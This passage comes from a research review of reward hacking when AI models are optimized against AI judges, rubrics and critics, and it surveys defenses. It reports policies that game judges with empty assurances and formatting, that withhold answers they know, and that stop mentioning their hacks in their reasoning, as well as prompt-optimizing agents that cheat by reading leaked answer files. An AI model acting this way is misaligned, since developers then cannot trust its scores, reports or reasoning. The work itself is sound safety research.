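where J is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far a panel's average score can overstate the quality of the answer it selects from K candidates. If the errors are light-tailed and average zero, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the panel's average error. For 100 candidates and judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 3.0 for one judge, 2.4 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.4 for five independent judges.

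Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among the judges cannot reveal errors that all of them share. When every judge adds a point for a confident tone, the scores are exactly what they would be if confident answers really were a point better. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases. If that measure is noisy, as another language model would be, its random errors look like errors that all the judges share. Using two outside measures with independent errors removes this distortion. Afrin and Shihab suggest measures of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a judge kept out of training.

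They also cite several studies that found correlated failures across large model families, including *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025). Individual judges can also make more wrong approvals than wrong rejections, and wrong approvals are more dangerous. In a test by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8 percent of science criteria and wrongly denied credit for 4.4 percent. A smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 31 percent and wrongly denied 1.5 percent.

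### Training against a panel

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model being trained was also the evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, close to what training on the correct answers achieved. With further training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times.

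The researchers then added three frozen evaluators from other model families and averaged the four log-probabilities. This rule is fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. With the panel, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

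Adding a few known answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10 percent of training problems, accuracy stayed stable. When they did so for 1 percent, it declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. It is unclear why 1 percent is enough, since empty assurances could still earn reward on the other 99 percent. If the result holds on harder tasks, it would be a practical defense for any task where experts can settle a small sample of questions.

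Shared errors can also lead a policy to withhold good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5. With lenient judges, the policies learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance also tested judges with stricter thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained policy's answers. Training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2.

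The Llama policy's training set of 750 questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire, that it answered correctly. One strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions outside that set, the policy refused to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know," it gave the right capital for 94 percent of those it had refused, so it still had the knowledge. In another experiment with a more lenient grader, changing the verdicts on only those twelve training answers raised the refusal rate from 5 to 90 percent.

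A panel of judges did not correct this. When one of four judges from different laboratories rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies then refused to answer questions about 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

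A panel is best at removing errors that its judges don't share, but the same experiments show why this may accomplish little. When a judge wrongly rewarded a particular answer, the policy mostly memorized that answer for that one question. Judges accepted their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. A judge's doubts about a whole category of question did carry over to new questions, as did a preference for long answers, and a panel is worst at removing such biases when its judges share them.

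Yue and Vance also trained a policy without an outside judge. They rewarded it for giving the answer that most samples from the untrained model agreed on, and for abstaining when the samples disagreed. On new questions, its true reward was on average within 0.2 points (out of 100) of that of a policy trained on the correct answers, and it kept about nine in ten of the capitals. This method works for short answers that a program can compare, but it has no clear equivalent for essays, and it can't correct the untrained model's confident errors.

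### Dropping rubric criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy a generic criterion such as "well-organized," every later training step rewards it again. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes making that reward unreliable by ignoring a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. The judge already grades the full rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

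Suppose two answers each score 10 points above the average for their prompt. One gets all 10 points from a single criterion, and the other gets one point from each of ten. If the method drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 5 points. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 10, while the second's is between 3 and 7 about 89 percent of the time. The variance of the lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of the squared contributions, where f is the probability of dropping each criterion. That is 25 for the first answer and 2.5 for the second. The policy should therefore learn more slowly from answers that exploit a single criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

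They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested each policy on questions with different rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, graded the answers, and its grades served as the gold reward. The table shows the average gold score in percent over steps 400 to 600, after overoptimization had begun.

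| Policy and subject | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains therefore held on a judge that wasn't used in training, but dropout only slowed the decline. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks differed little, at 67.5 and 69.8 in science and 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine. Dropout is therefore mainly useful when the developer doesn't know where the peak is, since a developer who could stop training there would gain little from it.

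Dropout does not seem to work merely by slowing all learning. Policies trained with and without it earned nearly the same reward on their training questions. At points in training when GPT-4o-mini was crediting 40 percent of the medical criteria that Claude rejected, the gold score was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without it. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

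The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Yang and colleagues trained almost every configuration only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, which they trained twice. It had the largest medical gain in one run but averaged 23.1 in the other, about the same as training on the full rubric. The science gains are larger and so less likely to be due to chance, although those runs were not repeated.

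A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If two criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time, whereas dropping them as a block removes both half the time. The researchers report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain again depends on which of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs they use for comparison. Neither method can help with an incomplete rubric, because removing criteria at random never adds one that penalizes false claims or padding.

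### Attacking rubrics before training

Language models now write many of the rubrics that developers use for training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward honesty when a question has no supportable answer. Each of its 169 tasks includes a few documents and a question that calls for a conclusion the documents do not support. A hidden certificate lists what an honest answer may and may not claim.

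One task asked for a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents reported no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%," treating an absence of evidence as evidence of no effect. An attacking model that could see the rubric gave this wrong answer and scored 100 out of 100. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would have rewarded it. An honest answer explaining that nobody could derive the number scored 36.

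The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, the share of rubrics the attacker exploited ranged from 8 percent for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26 percent for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36 to 98 percent. The attacker exploited none of the reference rubrics that followed the certificates on those same 45 tasks, so better criteria can prevent exploitation, at least by this attacker. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly, lowering the rate from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5 and from 67 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5.

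These percentages depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only that model. The exploitation rate was 33 percent with Claude Opus 5, 67 percent with a Gemini model and 76 percent with a GPT-5.6 model. The researchers also did not train a policy. A policy in training usually can't read the rubric and has to find flaws by trial and error, so the results show which flaws exist but not how often a policy would find them during training.

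*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that uses similar attacks to repair rubrics before training starts. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, if a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. If a separate check confirms that the flaw is real and serious, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if it lowers the bad answer's reward and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

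The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing out complete bad answers. The rubrics barely grew longer, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. The repaired rubrics also did better than the originals with each of five other judges.

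The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 user requests, with a small KL penalty. The policies trained on repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods, though often by small margins. On one benchmark that adjusts for answer length, the 7-billion-parameter policy beat the reference model's answers 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for the best alternative. GPT-4.1 judged the final answers, while GPT-4.1-mini had supplied the training reward. Two models from the same family may share errors, so the gains might not hold with an unrelated judge. The researchers call the results indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

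RubricArmor also relies on one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to write the rubrics, attack them, confirm the flaws and make the repairs. If that model treats an absence of trials as meaning zero effect, it may miss the flaw in the ivermectin rubric. Developers could easily use a different model to confirm flaws, and the large differences among the models that checked answers in *ImpossibleRubrics* suggest that this could matter. The method requires several rounds of model calls per rubric, but only once, before training.

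### Judges that fall behind the policy

A judge can become less reliable when the answers it reads change, even if nobody has trained a policy to exploit it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained the judges on solutions from older models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and tested them on solutions from newer models, which solved 42 to 50 percent. Across nine combinations of judge and training method, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer models' solutions. Training the judges on the newer models' solutions instead raised accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

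Updating a judge in this way requires trustworthy labels for the new answers. Singh and colleagues had the correct solutions, which developers lack on the tasks where they most need a judge. The judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, so retraining on new answers to old questions may not be enough.

Training a policy against a fixed judge can cause a larger decline. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained policies to summarize text using GPT-4 as the judge. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. With a Llama judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Some of this decline may be statistical, because correlation tends to fall when the answers become more similar in quality, even if the judge scores each one just as accurately.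 But adding bullet points and headers raised scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing the content lowered them by 0.08, so the policies were probably exploiting the judges' bias toward formatting.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a method that updates the evaluator along with the policy. A rubric-writing model reads several of the policy's current answers to a prompt and writes yes-or-no criteria that distinguish them. A frozen model applies the criteria, and the policy trains on the resulting scores. The rubric writer is then retrained on answers from the improved policy.

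The rubric writer earns reward for criteria that split the answers. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is p(1 − p), which is zero when all or none meet it and highest, at 0.25, when half do. This reward doesn't depend on whether the distinction is a good one. Reversing every verdict would leave it unchanged, even though the worst answers would then score highest. The researchers therefore also reward the writer when its criteria correctly order a set of seven answers that already have a trusted ranking.

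An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat a reference model on 67.1 percent of prompts in one benchmark, compared with 58.5 percent for a policy trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. The advantage held when GPT-4.1, which had no part in training, compared the answers. In a second round, updating the rubric writer on the current policy's answers produced larger gains on all four benchmarks than keeping the previous writer. The extra calls to the rubric writer and the frozen model slow down training.

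These results support updating the evaluator, but they are weaker evidence about overoptimization. The comparison covers two rounds and final benchmark scores, and does not track how far the proxy reward departs from a gold reward over a long run. The model that applies the criteria never changes, so the policy can still exploit its errors. The trusted rankings cover answers from older models, so they can correct the direction of a criterion only to the extent that those answers resemble the policy's current ones.

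A changing evaluator also makes overoptimization harder to detect. Gao and colleagues could compare proxy and gold scores over a whole run because their proxies were fixed. With DynamicRubric, scores of 0.7 in consecutive rounds may reflect entirely different criteria, so developers would need a separate, unchanging test to tell whether the policy was still improving. In their formula for repeated retraining, Gao and colleagues also assume that each round brings fresh labels from the gold source, whereas DynamicRubric gets its new criteria from another model.

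Changing the evaluator during training offers little protection by itself. Rentschler and Roberts used the policy as its own evaluator, so the evaluator changed at every training step. Accuracy over a normal run was about the same as with a frozen copy of the policy as evaluator, and accuracy still collapsed when training continued. The updates gave the evaluator no new information about which answers were correct.

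### Rewarding one step at a time

Another approach limits which behavior the optimizer can reinforce. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) for tasks with several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end can reinforce everything that led to it. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program that must pass them. Weak tests make the later reward easier to earn, so the agent can learn to write weak tests even if no one would approve of them. Under MONA, the agent's reward for the tests depends on how useful an overseer expects them to be, not on whether the program later succeeds.

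This removes the incentive to set up a later exploit, provided that the overseer recognizes bad steps. A policy can still fool the overseer within a single step, as happened in most of the experiments with AI judges. If the overseer lacks foresight and the best plan begins with a step that looks pointless, the agent earns no reward for taking that step, even when the plan would have succeeded. The scheme for summarizing books used a similar restriction, rewarding each summary only at its own level.

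Unlike a KL penalty, MONA allows large changes in the policy's behavior but keeps distant consequences from reinforcing them. An AI judge could supply MONA's approval, and a critic could help the judge examine each step, but errors shared by both would still enter the reward.

### Testing defenses together

Most of these experiments change one defense at a time, so it is hard to tell whether one can replace another. Coste and colleagues could answer that question for reward-model ensembles because they varied the ensemble and the KL penalty separately. Kenton and colleagues do not report whether their debate runs had a KL penalty. Yue and Vance trained policies against a panel, with a KL penalty but no critic.

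A more informative experiment would train policies with and without a critic, with one judge and with several, and at a range of KL weights. Tasks with known answers would supply the gold reward. If a critic makes the KL penalty unnecessary, the best KL weight should fall to zero when a critic is used. If the critic and the penalty address different errors, using both should give a higher gold reward than using either alone. The critic and the panel might also overlap, since a panel may share the bias that a critic exploits. The runs would have to continue well past the peak in gold reward, because many of these defenses differ mainly in what happens afterward.

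Akter and colleagues give a smaller example of defenses working together. Hardening a judge against gaming reduced the share of outputs that gamed it from 19.2 to 12.4 percent. Their detector, which compares how a judge responds to changes in format and to changes in content, still found remaining gaming with 71 percent precision. In other runs, the detector triggered countermeasures such as switching judges at random, penalizing formatting and filtering the training data. People preferred the resulting policies 8.3 percentage points more often, and monitoring added 2 to 4 percent to the cost of training. The detector needs some human-labeled examples at the start and can find only the kinds of gaming that its format and content changes are designed to expose.

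## Reports from working training and optimization pipelines

Developers' accounts of their own pipelines can show that reward hacking happens outside experiments designed to produce it. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a working pipeline has many parts and developers seldom repeat an expensive run to find out which part mattered. They also can't show how often hacking goes unnoticed, since developers can report only what somebody noticed. If an account mentions no problem, the pipeline may have worked well, nobody may have looked for problems, or the developer may have chosen not to disclose them.

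### Constitutional AI's overtrained models

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to handle harmful requests without human labels of harmfulness. The researchers gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose the reply that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. They used the probability the model assigned to each reply as a preference label. They then trained a single reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline was ordinary RLHF, with the same settings as the team's earlier runs. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the policy therefore trained against a reward model that imitated an AI's labels, not against the AI judge itself.

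Crowdworkers who compared the finished models rated those trained on AI labels as more harmless than those trained on human labels. But with too much training, the policy became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added the same reassuring phrases to most of its replies. When asked whether one race is superior to others, it firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued exactly as they were. The researchers recognized this as an example of Goodhart's law.

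Policies trained on human labels of harm in the same project developed a different fault. They became more evasive late in training, and crowdworkers rated them as less harmless. Bai and colleagues suspect that the people who labeled the training data had favored evasive replies, whereas those who rated the finished models had instructions to prefer replies that explained the objection. In this case, replacing human labels with AI labels changed which flaw the policy exaggerated but did not eliminate the problem.

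The researchers responded mainly by changing the labels. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and they drew a principle at random for each comparison, which made the reward model's scores more robust. Drawing principles at random averages out the quirks of any one principle's wording, but the same model applied all 16 principles, so its own biases stayed in the labels.

They also made the labels less confident. When the labeling model reasoned before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability near 100 percent, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent helped more. This is probably because the tighter limit leaves the policy much less to gain by moving from a good reply to an extreme one. Under the Bradley–Terry model,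 a 99 percent preference implies a score difference of about 4.6 points between two replies, while a 60 percent preference implies only about 0.4.

If training also includes a KL penalty with a fixed weight, shrinking the differences between scores makes the penalty relatively stronger. Some of the benefit of less confident labels could therefore come from strengthening this older defense. Bai and colleagues judged these changes mostly by reading samples, so their account doesn't show how much each one contributed.

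In an earlier stage of the pipeline, the model criticized its own reply according to a principle and then revised it, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised replies were usually less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. A critic can thus appear useful in a pipeline even when its critiques contribute little.

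### Kimi K2's self-critique

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent pipeline, in which the policy judges some of its own responses. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to train a model with about a trillion parameters. When a program or a known answer could show whether a response was right, the reward came from that check. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the model wrote several responses, then acted as the critic and ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

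The critic follows three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe good conversation in general, and people write others for particular types of request. The third kind is prescriptive rubrics, which Moonshot AI added to prevent reward hacking. According to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, these forbid opening with praise and justifying the response. Both rules target tricks that policies have used on judges in controlled experiments, such as self-praise. But like the word limit in debate training, they block only exploits that someone has already thought of. The rubrics can also introduce biases. One core rubric calls for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice, which could reward false confidence on a question that has no clear answer.

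Moonshot AI first trains the critic on preference data, then keeps updating it during reinforcement learning with the current policy's responses to tasks that have verifiable rewards. These updates give the critic new information about which responses are correct. Rentschler and Roberts found that such information kept accuracy stable even when it covered only a tenth of the problems. Moonshot AI's design is consistent with that result, but it also assumes that what the critic learns from mathematics and code carries over to essays and conversation. Checking proofs can teach a critic to notice missing steps, but it is less clear how it would teach the critic to stop preferring a flattering tone.

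Moonshot AI also kept a relative of the KL penalty. For each response, training minimizes

(r − r̄ − τ log(π/π_old))²,

where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for the same prompt, and π/π_old is how many times more likely the response has become since the previous version of the policy. The weight τ controls how far the policy can move. If τ is 1 and a response scores half a point above average, the loss is lowest when the response has become about 1.65 times as likely, and moving further raises the loss again.

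The limit applies to how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, not from the original. A kind of response that kept its half-point lead through ten updates could become about 150 times as likely. The RLAC experiments limited their policy in the same way.

Three other measures restrict the policy more directly:

- A cap on response length, with a penalty for exceeding it. Moonshot AI introduced the cap to save computing power, but it also removes one of the easiest ways to exploit a judge.
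- An additional training term that rewards the policy for reproducing hand-picked, high-quality examples, so that it does not forget them.
- A "hack-check" on tasks that test whether the model follows instructions. It looks for responses that claim to have met a requirement without doing so.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* does not compare runs with and without these measures or plot gold reward over training. The finished model won 85 percent of its comparisons in the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, but an AI judge decides those, and Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy won about 90 percent. A July 2025 ranking based on more than 3,000 human votes put the model fifth overall, which is better evidence that self-critique did no obvious damage. That evidence is still limited, because test users also liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

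### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

Developers often detect reward hacking by reading what a model writes before it answers. Basing the reward on the same text can ruin this check, because a policy that loses reward for writing about a shortcut can either give up the shortcut or keep using it without mentioning it.

Google analyzed an existing small training run, which did not contribute to any production model, to estimate how training affects a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while hacking-related terms became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

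If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

Unlike most reports of this kind, Google's account includes a comparison. In a similar run where the process that set the reward no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning its hacks, although it is only one pair of runs.

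The passage Cheng quotes doesn't specify whether an AI grader, a fixed rule or something else applied the pressure, so the run is not clear evidence about AI judges. But an AI judge could easily have the same effect, because a language model told to mark down cheating will do so wherever it finds it, including in the reasoning. The simplest precaution is to hide the reasoning from the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debates, and leave it for monitors whose findings don't affect the reward. This preserves a way to notice overoptimization but doesn't prevent it.

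Developers also test finished models for reward hacking. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists such tests among the evaluations Anthropic ran before release. These tests can detect reward hacking that remains after training, but a developer who finds it still has to work out whether the judge, the rubric or a faulty automatic test caused it.

### Optimizing prompts against a judge

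Optimization against an AI judge can also go wrong when no model is being trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that improve their own prompts. In these systems, one language model rewrites the instructions for another, a judge or an automatic metric scores the results, and the system keeps the revisions that score better. The tasks were mostly reviews of contracts and legal compliance, with a smaller set on code quality.

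For the code reviews, the optimizer revised the judge's prompt until the judge's ratings exactly matched those of senior engineers on 12 of a subset of 15 code directories (80 percent). On the full set of 54, they matched on 28 (51.9 percent). If the judge's results on the subset stayed the same, its ratings matched on only 16 of the other 39 directories (41 percent).

Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting on the small subset, which is plausible, but two other factors probably contributed. People rated only those 15 directories. A model that Wahi's team had adjusted to match the engineers rated the other 39, so some of the disagreement may come from that model's errors. Chance may also have raised the agreement on the first 15, since a judge whose true agreement rate was only 65 percent would match at least 12 of 15 ratings about one time in six. The safest lesson is that a developer shouldn't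 trust a judge's agreement with people when it is measured on the same few cases used to tune the judge.

Wahi's team also tried to improve the judge by rewriting its rubric. Four rounds of stricter definitions and added rules left agreement on the full set at or below the original 46.3 percent. Asking the judge to explain its score before giving it, with the same rubric, then raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. Wahi concludes that constraining how the judge answers works better than giving it more advice. But the final prompt produced agreement on only three more directories than the original, and the team ran each version once.

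Further instructions might not fix some of the judge's errors. For example, it praised a library's error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. The judge had noticed the relevant code but weighed it wrongly.

Once an optimizer was involved, such errors affected which revisions it kept. In one task, the optimizer learned which stock phrases the judge favored and had the system put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80 percent, but the system got no better at finding problems in contracts. In another case, a software bug had reversed some of the human labels, and the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match them. Any method that anchors a judge to trusted answers carries the same risk, because the optimizer will also follow mistakes in those answers.

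The most extreme scores came from agents that found files containing the expected answers. They passed all 47 contract cases, but only 68.1 percent when the team removed the files and the agents' tools. The team discovered the cheating because one case had a reference answer that no honest reviewer would have given. It now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These cases can reveal a leaked answer or a judge that accepts almost anything, but they are unlikely to reveal a judge's preference for certain phrases.

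The team's other defenses limit what the optimizer can do. No component may both propose and apply a revision. A program rejects any revision that makes too many edits, adds too many examples or changes the required output format, and a language model that reviews the revisions can't overrule the program. The limit on edits works roughly like Moonshot AI's penalty on a policy, restricting how much each step changes but not the total change. The system also undoes any revision that lowers the measured score.

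In about 50 rounds of optimization, these checks stopped 13 revisions. Six had passed both the program and the reviewing model before they lowered the score, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The reviewer predicted the effects of revisions poorly because it reads only their text. The 13 cases don't show how many bad revisions got through. When an AI judge produces the score, a revision that exploits the judge raises the score, so the system keeps the revision.

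Testing on held-out cases has the same weakness. On the largest set of contracts, the score rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held-out cases. This is some evidence that the system did not just memorize the first group. But the same judge scored both groups, so stock phrases that raise scores in one should also raise them in the other. Detecting that kind of hacking requires a different judge, such as a person who reads a sample of the answers.

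### Disclosed practice

None of these accounts compares otherwise identical runs with and without a KL penalty, a panel of judges or early stopping. They show which defenses developers kept or added, but not which ones were needed.

| Pipeline | Reward source | Defenses stated | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | Reward model trained on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness | Rewritten and randomly drawn principles, less confident labels, training settings kept from RLHF | Harsh or formulaic replies after too much training; frequency undisclosed |
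| Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*) | The model's own rubric-based comparisons, plus verifiable rewards on other tasks | Critic updates from verifiable tasks, rubrics against hacking, hack-check, length cap, limit on each policy update | Undisclosed; no gold reward over training |
| Small training run at Google (Cheng) | Not identified in the quoted passage | None stated in the quoted passage; a comparison run hid the reasoning | Unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent of all hacks |
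| Prompt optimization (Wahi) | AI judges and automatic metrics | Separated roles, fixed checks that overrule the AI reviewer, held-out and planted cases, isolated test environments | Exploited phrasing, leaked answers, judge agreement of 80 percent on a subset and 51.9 percent overall; undetected hacking unknown |
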